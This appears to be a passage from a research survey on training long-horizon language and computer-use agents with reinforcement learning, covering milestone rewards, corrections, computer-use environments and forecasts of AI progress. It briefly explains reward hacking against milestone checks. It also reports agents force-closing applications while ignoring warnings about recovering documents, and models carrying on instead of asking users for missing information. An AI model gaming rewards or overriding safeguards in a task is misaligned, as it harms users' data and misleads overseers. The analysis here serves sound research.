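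Critics can be hard to train. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that a critic is often about as large as the agent and that its predictions become less reliable over long responses. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a critic to GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. With 1.5 billion parameters, the agent trained with a critic succeeded in 54.4 percent of tasks, against 72.8 percent for the agent trained with GRPO. With 7 billion, the agent trained with a critic did slightly better (80.4 against 77.6 percent).

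### Discounting and unfinished games

With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward n steps later counts for γⁿ of its value, so rewards more than about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps away have little influence. Discounting reduces the noise from distant events, but the agent also learns less about the distant effects of its actions, even with a perfect critic.

OpenAI lengthened the reward horizon of its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, during the project. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. The agent acted 7.5 times per second, so 6,300 steps last 14 minutes. A factor of 0.998 would have given a horizon of only about 67 seconds. The high factor gave more weight to destroying towers and winning the game than to quick gains such as killing an opponent.

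OpenAI Five also learned from games that were still in progress. A game had about 20,000 steps and lasted about 45 minutes, or roughly 90 minutes in training, where games ran at half speed. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the machines sent training data every 256 steps, about once a minute. Training used the critic's prediction in place of the rewards from the rest of the game. With λ = 0.95, errors more than 256 steps away would have had almost no weight anyway.

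This allows training before an episode ends, which is impossible when comparing the final results of a group of episodes. A language-model agent could in principle learn from the first ten minutes of a two-hour task in the same way. But OpenAI Five also received rewards for events such as collecting resources, and its developers considered these rewards important for success. On a task with only a final reward, updates made before the episode ends would depend entirely on the critic's predictions.

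### Four milestones in a 100-step task

A milestone is an intermediate result that a program can check, such as a successful login or a file in the right format. The reward for reaching a milestone goes to the steps that led to it. SandMLE's medal thresholds and QwenGyre's scores for unfinished projects also give partial credit, but only once, at the end of the episode.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and has reliable milestones after steps 20, 40, 60 and 80. The agent gets through each stretch of 20 steps half the time and cannot continue after a failure, so it finishes the task in one of 32 attempts (0.5⁵). Of 64 attempts, on average 32 fail before the first milestone, 30 reach at least one milestone but don't finish, and 2 succeed.

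A group of 16 attempts contains no success about 60 percent of the time ((31/32)¹⁶ ≈ 0.60). With only a final reward, the agent can therefore learn from only about 25 of the 64 attempts on average. With milestone rewards, it can learn from nearly all 64, because the 16 attempts in a group almost never all get equally far.

The additional signal is mostly about the early part of the task. To learn about a particular stretch, the training program needs at least one attempt that got through it and one that failed there:

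| Stretch | Attempts that reach it, out of 16 | Groups with both a success and a failure there |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–20 | 16 | almost 100% |
| Steps 21–40 | 8 | 98% |
| Steps 41–60 | 4 | 77% |
| Steps 61–80 | 2 | 41% |
| Steps 81–100 | 1 | 15% |

The first updates teach the agent little about finishing an episode, but they make it better at the early parts. More attempts then reach the later parts, which makes later updates more useful.

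Wang, Yan and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their method, BEACON, detects changes such as picking up or heating an object and divides each episode at these points. Steps closer to a milestone earn more, with the reward shrinking by 5 percent per step of distance. The program compares these rewards only among attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds the usual comparison of final results:

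advantage = advantage from the final result + weight × advantage within the stretch

Under GRPO, 39 to 47 percent of attempts reached a milestone but failed the task. BEACON raised the success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 72.8 to 91.4 percent on all ALFWorld tasks, and from 53.5 to 92.9 percent on the longest. BEACON reached 60 percent success after 50 updates, compared with 120 for GRPO. The longest tasks are those whose shortest solution has more than seven steps, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that take several hours.

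The researchers report that the share of useful attempts rose from 23.7 to 82.0 percent. This overstates the gain because they count every failed attempt under GRPO as useless, even in groups that contain a success. Their count of near-zero advantages is a better measure. At the end of training, about 55 percent of samples had a near-zero advantage under GRPO, compared with about 10 percent under BEACON.

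The benefit depends on good milestones and on how the program divides the credit. With five randomly chosen points per episode as milestones, success was 74.2 percent, hardly better than GRPO. With real milestones but equal credit for every step before them, success was 71.8 percent. Success was still 82.8 percent when half the real milestones were left out.

Many tasks have no ready-made milestones. *MileGPO* (2026) describes a method that finds candidate milestones by looking for situations that recur in successful attempts. Some of these have nothing to do with the success and could make the credit noisier, so the method gives more weight to candidates with stronger evidence.

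### Restarting from the middle

A developer can also measure the value of a midpoint by saving the state there and letting the agent continue from it several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point.

In the example above, only one attempt in 16 reaches the fourth milestone. Once the developer has saved such an attempt, 16 continuations from that milestone take 320 steps in total, a fifth of the steps in a full group. They almost certainly include both successes and failures, so the agent can learn about the last stretch from them. If the whole task takes two hours, each continuation takes 24 minutes.

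Checking every step this way takes too much computation. With 16 continuations after each of the 100 steps, a single episode would require about 79,000 more steps, the equivalent of 792 full attempts. At a success rate of 50 percent, an estimate from 16 continuations would still have a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, too large to reveal a step that changes the chance of success by 5 points. A developer also cannot rewind a task in which the agent has already sent a real payment.

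One way to choose the restart points is to branch where the model becomes uncertain. Wu and colleagues tested such a method, ARPO, on travel planning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.5 percent of the time when trained with ARPO, compared with 30.1 percent with GRPO. At 3 billion parameters the two methods performed almost the same. At 7 billion, ARPO did worse than GRPO (58.3 percent against 62.8) and training took 547 chip-hours instead of 368.

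Some methods use intermediate states that several completed episodes have in common. According to *TRCA* (2026), GiGPO compares the actions the agent took in the same situation across different attempts, so it needs no extra episodes. In tests by Wang, Yan and colleagues, it raised the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8 to 86.1 percent. They note that situations repeat less often as episodes get longer and more varied. On a computer desktop, two long attempts may have no state in common after the first few actions.

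### Judging single steps

A judge model can score steps whose results no program can check. *Autorubric* reports a cost of 2.3 cents per judgment for research reports. At that rate, judging 100 steps would cost $2.30, compared with $8 for running the two-hour episode in the earlier examples. Judging would cost more if the judge had to reread a long history at every step.

It is also unclear what counts as a good step. Opening the wrong file may waste time, or it may help rule out an explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues list further problems with trained step judges: people have to label many steps, artificial labels are noisy, and the judges often do poorly on unfamiliar problems. Their method needs no judge and gives a bonus to steps after which the model is more certain about what to do next, but this can reward a model that is certain about the wrong thing.

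Another weakness of a score is that it marks a step as bad without showing what the agent should have done instead. If no attempt contains the right action, the agent has nothing to imitate.

### Written corrections

Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, use written feedback to supply the missing alternative. After a failed attempt, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model reads the whole episode, picks at most three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes a correction for each.
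2. The program returns to the history before each of these steps and adds the correction. It records how likely the model now considers each token of the original action.
3. The program adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without seeing the correction.

The third stage minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

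loss = sum over the chosen steps of KL(without correction ‖ with correction)

Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of choosing the wrong function and a 20 percent chance of choosing the right one. After it reads the correction, those chances become 10 and 90 percent. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9), or about 2 bits. It falls to zero once the model chooses the right function as often without the correction as with it. This method works even if every attempt in a group fails.

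The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four attempts per task and measured its average success rate:

| Training | BFCL | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO, final reward only | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback applied to the whole episode | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Feedback on every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| HINT-SD, first faulty step only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| HINT-SD, up to three faulty steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

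HINT-SD's largest gain over feedback on every turn was 13.6 percentage points, on BFCL. Its training steps were also 2.26 times faster, taking 37 seconds instead of 85, because it wrote and applied feedback for fewer turns. Steps this fast mean the episodes were short. If episodes took two hours, saving less than a minute of processing per step would hardly matter, but learning more from each failure still would.

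The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO received little training signal on AppWorld. At a success rate of 6 percent, about 78 percent of groups of four rollouts contain no success. Larger groups might have narrowed the gap.

A separate test supports the idea that a correction's placement matters. The untrained model received the same correction either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty step. On BFCL, the success rate rose by 2.7 points with the correction at the start and by 8.7 points with it just before the faulty step. On AppWorld, the corresponding gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

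Faulty steps are harder to find when the error is less obvious than a failed command. For errors in reasoning or tracking the situation, Yeo and colleagues' model picked exactly the same turn as a stronger model 57 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for failed commands. Nobody checked whether the stronger model was right. Using the stronger model to write the feedback raised the BFCL result to 48.6 percent, so the quality of the corrections matters too.

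### Hints instead of rewards

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, kept the rewards the same and changed what the agent sees. In the first 100 updates, the environment sometimes suggested a useful action early in an episode, such as entering the laboratory to find equipment. In the next 100, it instead gave fuller information later in the episode, such as progress on the task. The hints make success more frequent, so the agent can learn from more groups. The tests used the ordinary environment without hints.

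Across two model sizes and three training methods, the average score rose by 2.8 percentage points, with gains from 0.7 to 4.6. Some scores fell on tasks where the agent should have questioned the request. One model's score dropped from 41 to 34 percent when users had left out necessary information. The researchers suspect that the model learned from the hints to carry on instead of asking.

Hints can also distort the comparison within a group. An attempt that receives a useful hint may succeed while an equally skilful attempt without it fails, so the training program credits the wrong actions. When attempts in the same group received different hints, training became erratic. The hints did not help on AppWorld, where the agent still never earned a positive reward.

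### When elaborate rewards did not help

Small models seem to benefit most from elaborate rewards. In their travel-planning experiment, Wu and colleagues also trained two smaller models and tested a staged scheme, which started with the detailed score for a plan and ended with pass or fail:

| Model size | Pass or fail | Detailed score | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
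| 3 billion | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The test had 1,000 tasks, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The staged scheme's lead at 1.5 billion parameters is within that range, but its deficit at 7 billion is probably not due to chance, unless results varied a lot between training runs. A larger model succeeds more often from the start and needs intermediate goals less.

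Training on the detailed score also hurt performance outside travel planning. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9 percent before reinforcement learning and 36.7 percent after training on the detailed score. Training on a coarser score, which rewarded only complete groups of requirements, gave 42.9 percent. The model trained on the detailed score had apparently adapted too closely to the format of the travel task.

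All these rewards came at the end of the episode, and the example plans used for imitation took only about nine tool calls. The comparison is therefore a reason to be wary of complicated reward schemes, but it doesn't test milestone rewards in tasks that take hours.

### Learning to please the predictor

The main objection to step rewards is that they rely on a critic, judge or milestone check to measure progress. If the measure is wrong, the agent learns to score well on it instead of completing the task. The weak final checks described earlier have the same problem, but step rewards give the agent many more chances to find errors to exploit.

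Suppose each milestone in the 100-step example earns 0.1 and finishing earns 1. A shortcut that reaches all four milestones but makes it impossible to finish earns 0.4. The proper method earns only 0.125 on average at first, because the agent gets through each stretch half the time. Training will therefore favour the shortcut, even though the reward for finishing is larger than all the milestone rewards combined. The proper method earns more than the shortcut only once the agent gets through each stretch about 73 percent of the time.

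Checking the final outcome therefore limits the damage only if the agent already succeeds often enough. How much the check matters also depends on the task. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the final result from BEACON's advantage, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 23.4 percent, because actions there can reach a milestone and still lead to failure. In a simulated online shop, where milestones followed the path to the right product, success fell only from 75.6 to 67.9 percent and stayed above GRPO's 56.8 percent.

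Potential-based shaping offers stronger protection. The developer gives each state a score, called its potential, and rewards only changes in it:

shaped reward = reward + γ × potential after the step − potential before it

If the potential rises by 0.1 per milestone and returns to zero when the episode ends, the shortcut gains 0.4 along the way and loses it at the end. Its total is zero, while the proper method earns 0.03 on average. An agent also cannot gain reward by undoing and repeating a milestone. Schulman and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and others that this kind of shaping does not change which behaviour is best. A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning.

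The guarantee holds only if the training program credits each step with all later rewards. When it does, the potential reduces noise in the credit for individual steps, but makes no difference to a method such as GRPO that compares only whole-episode totals. The temporal-difference error is itself a shaped reward, with the critic's prediction as the potential. If λ is well below 1, the deduction at the end has little effect on the credit for early steps, and the critic's mistakes can again distort what the agent learns. OpenAI Five used the same setting to learn from unfinished games.

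A judge that rewards actions directly, without scoring the states before and after them, lacks this protection. Neither shaping nor an outcome check helps if the final verifier accepts faulty work.

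## Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a desktop or web browser through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Checking the result is usually quick, so most of the delay comes from the episode itself.

### Where the time goes

Every step includes a screenshot, a call to the model, and a wait for the page or application to respond. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, the program paused for three seconds after every action.

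The table below uses the averages from those tests to estimate roughly how an episode's time is divided. It counts every tool call as one action with a three-second pause. The other times are assumed: the model writes 50 tokens per second, capturing and reading a screenshot takes two seconds per step, and starting the virtual machine and scoring the result take two minutes in total.

| Minutes per episode (rounded) | Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | GPT-5.5, several actions per step |
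|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses after actions | 16 | 24 | 7 |
| Writing | 50 | 75 | 12 |
| Screenshots | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Start and scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 79 | 104 | 25 |

Generating tokens takes the most time here because these models reason at length. For a model that generates few tokens, the fixed delays matter more. In the timings by Aggarwal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took about 8.8 seconds per step at its low reasoning setting and 8.2 at medium, even though it generated more than four times as many tokens per step at medium. Almost all of that time must have gone into something other than generating tokens.

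Agents also choose to wait, and waiting made up 13.9 percent of all actions in the analysed *OSWorld 2.0* episodes. An agent's slowness can even make a task impossible. In one hotel booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page, and by the time the agent clicks the advertisement's close button, the button has moved.

Reading screenshots is expensive as well as slow. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task but generated only 37,100 tokens. Even at $100 per million tokens, those would cost less than $4, so most of the cost presumably came from reading the screen and the history again at every step. At $25.50 per episode, the hypothetical run of 25,600 episodes would cost about $650,000, three times the earlier estimate. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reading by replacing old screenshots with a short placeholder while keeping the agent's reasoning and actions.

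Agents can save much more time by avoiding the screen. In Bowen Wang's slides on *CUA-Gym*, screen-based agents needed hours per *OSWorld 2.0* task, while agents with only a command line needed minutes. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 43 steps.

### Starting again from the same state

Every attempt at a task has to start from the same state. For desktop tasks, this usually requires a separate virtual machine for each attempt. In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the original OSWorld machines used so much processing power that they often froze when many ran on one server, and they lost their network connections under heavy load. The researchers built a lighter version that can run several thousand desktops at once across a cluster.

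Live websites are harder to reset because the developer does not control them. They require logins, limit the number of requests and change without notice. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on real websites anyway. It reports that some sites blocked the agents, and that this happened more often as training went on. The researchers used a model to detect the blocks and kept a list of the sites responsible, because a blocked attempt fails however well the agent works.

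Some actions cannot be undone. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that a half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or buy a $5,000 item. Amazon therefore trains its agents on simulated websites, which it calls gyms.

Wang, Lu and colleagues built 94 imitation web applications for the same reason. A program can load any starting state into them, such as an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog of messages for another. Each attempt gets its own session, so many agents can use one copy of an application without seeing each other's changes. Episodes are faster and more reliable because the imitations leave out login procedures, network delays and rare server failures, but the agent never practises dealing with these.

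### Checking files and application data

In one CUA-Gym task, the agent manages an imitation of the online-shop software Shopify. It has to move all products from two vendors to a new vendor called UnifiedBrands, add a sentence to the end of their descriptions, and leave other vendors' products alone. Afterwards, a script reads the shop's data and awards up to one point:

| Check | Points |
|---|---|
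| The T-shirt has the new vendor | 0.25 |
| The mug has the new vendor | 0.25 |
| The T-shirt's description contains the sentence | 0.20 |
| The mug's description contains the sentence | 0.20 |
| The other two products have the same vendor and description as before | 0.10 |

The script always gives the same score for the same result, but it misses some errors. An agent would get full marks even if it deleted the old descriptions and left only the new sentence, or if it accidentally changed the price of another vendor's wallet.

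Writing such scripts by hand takes experts hours per task, so Wang, Lu and colleagues gave the work to coding agents:

1. One agent builds the starting state and an example of the correct final state.
2. A second agent writes the scoring script. It sees the task and both states but not the first agent's programs, so it cannot simply check for the steps that the first agent took.
3. The two agents revise their work until the script can tell the two states apart.
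4. Several model judgments and trial runs by a stronger agent filter out unclear or impossible tasks.

Scripts can also reject good work. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0 percent using only a command line. Bowen Wang manually reviewed the attempts and raised this score to 71.8 percent. The score of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 rose from 49.9 to 68.5 percent. If the review only turned failures into successes, the benchmark had rejected about a quarter of the successful attempts. Errors in the task descriptions caused some of these rejections. The rate may be lower for agents that work through the screen, as the benchmark was designed for them. The review didn't correct wrongly accepted attempts, so the revised scores may be somewhat too high.

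### Judging screenshots

A script cannot easily decide whether an edited image looks right or an email strikes the right tone. *OSWorld 2.0* uses model judges for such questions, which make up 11.5 percent of the total score. The judges answer yes-or-no questions rather than give an overall grade. *OSWorld 2.0* compared four judge models with people on three states from each of 20 tasks. The models agreed with people on 93.0 to 98.5 percent of the judged checkpoints and were generally more reliable on text than on images.

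If all checkpoints count equally, about three of the 27 in an average task need a judge. If judge errors are independent, the least accurate judge would get all three right about 80 percent of the time (0.93³) and the most accurate about 96 percent (0.985³). Judge errors therefore affect full completion more than partial scores.

On live websites, the developer cannot inspect the application's data and depends much more on judges. *WebGym* gives its judge a rubric that lists the facts an answer must contain. One task asks which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the groups but gave only general reasons. A judge that saw only the task accepted the answer, but one with the rubric rejected it, as did a human reviewer. *WebGym* also reports that model-written rubrics were sometimes too strict, which slowed learning slightly.

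Wang, Lu and colleagues prefer scripts because errors by visual judges can destabilise training. They cite an earlier project, ZeroGUI, in which wrongly accepted attempts destabilised training. *WebGym*'s gains show that training with a judge can still work.

A check of the final state also misses how the agent reached it. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45, for example by forcing applications to close. In one case, an agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. If the final files are correct, training on the final state alone rewards this behaviour as much as careful work.

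### What public training runs have achieved

ComputerRL (August 2025) was an early large run. Lai and colleagues first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts by several stronger models, using more than 180,000 correct steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 virtual desktops at once, with asynchronous updates. The agent could call ready-made functions as well as click, so one call could replace a series of clicks.

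During long training, the model assigned too much probability to its usual actions and tried fewer alternatives. The researchers countered this by alternating reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate its own successful episodes. The agent scored 48.1 percent on OSWorld, compared with 42.9 percent for OpenAI's agent at the time. The researchers credit reinforcement learning with a 64 percent relative improvement, which implies that the agent scored about 29 percent before it.

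*WebGym* has nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on websites absent from its training. They stress-tested their system by running 256 browsers on only 64 processors. Separate queues for page loads, screenshots and clicks reduced crashes and kept the chips that run the model from sitting idle while screenshot requests waited behind page loads.

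The training limit for easy, medium and hard tasks was at first 15, 30 and 45 steps:

| Training | Best score on unseen websites |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| Half the range of websites, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
| Full range, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% |
| Full range, easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Full range, mostly easy tasks | 38.2% |
| The same, with limits of 10, 20 and 30 steps | 42.9% |

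Cutting the step limits by a third improved the score by almost five points, more than any other change between training runs. With this mixture of tasks, the average limit fell from about 18 steps to 12. An episode of 12 steps lasts less than two minutes at the speed of Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison uses the highest score during each run, and most settings had only one run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

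CUA-Gym, published in May 2026, has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 94 are mock web applications and 16 are desktop programs. Wang, Lu and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks for reinforcement learning, after a short stage of imitation learning on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published attempt at the Shopify task takes 19 steps.

| Test | 35-billion model, before → after | 397-billion model, before → after |
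|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |
| WebArena (websites not used in training) | 40.8% → 44.5% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The gains on unfamiliar websites were smaller, and the largest runs were not repeated because of their cost.

The smaller model also learned to work in fewer steps. It went from about one tool call per step to between 1.4 and 1.9 after training, which shortened its episodes by 33 to 45 percent without lowering its performance. The researchers attribute the change to the step limit, because attempts that finished in time earned more reward than those that ran out of steps. The model grouped predictable actions, such as opening a menu, choosing "Export" and selecting PDF, but still looked at the screen when it could not predict the result. Agents in these runs also used the terminal more without being asked to, in 50 percent of OSWorld-Verified attempts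 instead of 20 percent.

Amazon describes longer episodes, of up to hundreds of steps, but doesn't report the number of tasks or machines, or any absolute scores. It recommends training on tasks that the agent currently completes about 30 to 70 percent of the time and giving partial credit for milestones. It also limits the influence of long failed episodes, whose many tokens could otherwise dominate an update.

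Other developers are working at a similar scale. *EvoCUA* generates tasks automatically and uses a very large system to run attempts in parallel. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes Qwen-CUA, a newer agent whose developers used long tasks with automatic checks and relied only on screenshots.

### Scarce tasks or slow episodes

Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that computer use has lagged behind mathematics and programming because there are too few tasks with reliable checks. A mathematics task needs only a question and an answer, whereas a computer-use task also needs a working environment and a scoring script that fits it. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues also consider environments and verifiers key, because human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect.

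The best evidence for this view is an experiment with three runs that differed only in the number of available tasks (1,400, 3,000 or 12,000). After the same number of updates, the run with the most tasks scored highest, so the greater variety of tasks itself helped. That run's score was still rising at the end.

The evidence about environments is weaker. Increasing their number from 10 to 80, with 3,000 example attempts in both cases, raised the score by 1.0 percentage point. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 in the 80 environments added another 1.9 points. The researchers conclude that more attempts cannot replace more environments, but they did not test 6,000 attempts in the original 10. They also used imitation for this experiment because running episodes for reinforcement learning would have been too expensive, so they did not directly test the claim that environments are the scarce resource.

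As episodes get longer, the main expense can shift from writing tasks to running them. Suppose an expert needs five hours at $50 an hour to write one task, for a total of $250. MiniMax M3, a cheap model, cost about $2.40 per *OSWorld 2.0* task for 327 steps. At the same price per step, 16 attempts of 30 steps would cost about $3.50, far less than writing the task. Sixteen long attempts by GPT-5.5 would cost $408, which is more than writing the task.

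Episode length affects elapsed time even more. Without asynchronous training, the invented run's 50 updates would take less than two hours with two-minute episodes and almost three days with 79-minute ones. Having many people or coding agents prepare tasks in parallel would not shorten this wait. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast about computer use concerned long episodes like these. Amazon's recipe is consistent with both views, since Amazon describes data as a major bottleneck and also reports that running episodes often takes most of the training time.

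If CUA-Gym's method of generating tasks works as well as its developers believe, tasks will become less scarce and episode time will matter more. Their main run already used only about a third of the tasks they had generated.

### Scores on long desktop tasks

The best agents now complete around 80 percent of the short tasks in the original OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* is much harder, and 70 percent of its tasks take a person more than an hour. The benchmark's June 2026 results, with a limit of 500 steps, were:

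| Model | Fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

In September, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra with partial scoring. The comparable figure is 54.8 percent, not 20.6, though differences in the agent program or judge could still account for part of the gap. A high partial score is also weak evidence of full completion. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

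Later tests have not always kept the original conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent combine screen actions with a command line, whereas most official results rely on screen actions. It also uses the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the agent, the judge and the simulated user, while the original tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

Agents do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models in this comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Length is not the only obstacle, so these results alone don't show that agents need training on longer episodes. Of the tasks that people can do in under 30 minutes, 44 percent were still hard for agents, often because they required precise timing or a careful look at an image. Raising the step limit did not help GPT-5.5, which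 completed about 14 percent of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Agents forgot instructions, missed new messages and spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and repairing mistakes.

Training on long episodes might teach an agent to avoid such failures, but a higher score does not prove that a developer used it. Bowen Wang reports that CUA-Gym training raised the larger model's *OSWorld 2.0* score from 10.9 to 24.0 percent. He does not say whether these scores measure full or partial completion, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The gain still suggests that practice on generated tasks, some as short as 19 steps, can help with work that takes people hours.

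Better pre-training, longer reasoning or more use of the command line could also raise a score. In Wang's comparison, Codex scored 36.8 percent without seeing the screen, higher than any screen-based agent. Leading developers do not publish the length of their training episodes, so outsiders cannot separate these causes.

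## Effects on the pace of AI progress

Long episodes make a training run slower and more expensive. How much they slow AI progress as a whole also depends on how well developers can compensate with more money, more machines and better methods. Most of the arguments came up in a mid-2025 disagreement about tax returns.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, gave these reasons to expect slow progress in computer use:

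- When tasks get longer, training episodes get longer too. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the task correctly.
- Computer use involves images and video, which take more computation than text even in short episodes.
- No large collection of recorded computer use exists for pre-training, whereas the internet supplied plenty of text.
- Ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, and Patel expected computer use to be harder.

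Episodes of the length he described now exist. Alibaba's software projects averaged 1.93 hours. The supply of practice tasks has improved faster than he expected. He had considered that models might write their own practice applications, but thought such ideas would take a long time to work. CUA-Gym, with 94 generated web applications, appeared 11 months later. Whether longer episodes slow progress also depends on what else changes at the same time, which the essay does not estimate.

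Patel offered an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from websites, email people for missing invoices, fill out the form and send it to the tax authority. He compared AI's ability to use computers in 2025 to its ability with language at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no system that could handle a week-long project alone.

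He also gave reasons why he might be wrong. Training on text may already teach a model much about how software works, and reinforcement learning may need less data than he assumed. The field also has far more computation and researchers than it had in GPT-2's time, which he thought might compensate.

### The forecast he disputed

Patel was responding to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic. According to his essay, they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, able to do a person's taxes on request. They were more cautious in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel's interview with them. Douglas was sure that by May 2026 an agent could apply three effects in Photoshop and that booking a flight would be a solved problem, but he did not expect an agent to do taxes with a high degree of trust by then. He was confident that agents could handle company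 expense reports by the end of 2026. When asked about a whole tax return, he said "if someone cares about it", by which he meant doing some reinforcement learning on interpreting the tax code.

Douglas saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, except that tasks with good feedback are slightly harder to set up for computer use. He thought laboratories had put more effort into coding because it was more valuable and easier to improve. He guessed that one person could solve the tax problem in a month.

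The two sides therefore disagree about what holds computer use back. If Douglas is right, an agent's ability at a task depends mostly on whether a laboratory chooses to train for it. Patel's argument implies that even a laboratory that tries hard will make slow progress, because each of the agent's attempts takes so long.

The low completion rates on *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026 cannot settle this, because either long episodes or low priority could be responsible.

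### Replies to Patel

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), rejected the premise that two hours must pass before anyone can check the work. An accountant's client can check individual parts of a tax return, and a developer can train an agent on those parts with quick feedback. He thinks almost all computer work is like this, and that its basic skills, such as clicking buttons and finding menu items, are quick to perform and easy to check. He also disputed Patel's count of two years for o1. He estimated that the work took about four months once people knew the idea was right.

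Experiments with shorter tasks only partly support Mowshowitz. Zhou and colleagues' agents did better on full-size contests after practising on tiny ones, but Motwani and colleagues' model hardly improved on chains of problems after practising on single ones. Checking each part of a task separately can also miss conflicts between parts. For example, an agent might enter the same hotel bill twice, once from an email and once from a card statement, and each entry would look correct on its own.

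Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, agreed with much of the essay. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles a reinforcement-learning update. Current AI systems are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgment, and they learn less from each experience. Greenblatt considered both weaknesses matters of degree and said both were improving. He expected developers to get around poor sample efficiency by building many training environments, using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and sharing what one model learns with all its copies.

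Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said his forecast for computer use was close to Patel's. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers around early 2028 and thought this roughly matched the tax task. He said this level of ability might correspond to month-long tasks rather than week-long ones, but the difference would be less than a year at the current rate of progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about eight months.

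Patel and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to learn on the job. Patel saw a 50 percent chance of this by 2032, and Kokotajlo saw the same chance by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought that AI programmers would speed up research enough for later discoveries to come sooner.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel turned to a different objection. Companies now build training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that nobody would need this approach if AI were close to learning as people do. Shorter episodes would not answer that objection, because developers would still have to prepare tasks for each skill.

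### When experiments take longer

Slow episodes also delay the people who design the training. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). When a model answers at once, researchers can test an idea and move on to the next. If it takes three hours or three weeks to answer, they have to wait that long for the result. They can run some experiments side by side, but often they need one result to decide what to try next. A team running one test after another could finish eight three-hour tests in a day, but only 17 three-week tests in a year.

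Brown considers the wait for results from long episodes the strongest case for long timelines to advanced AI. He expects the problem to be worst in fields such as drug discovery, where researchers may have to wait years to learn whether a drug extends life. But he points out that models can improve without thinking for much longer. OpenAI's o3 was far better than o1-preview, although it thought only somewhat longer on some questions.

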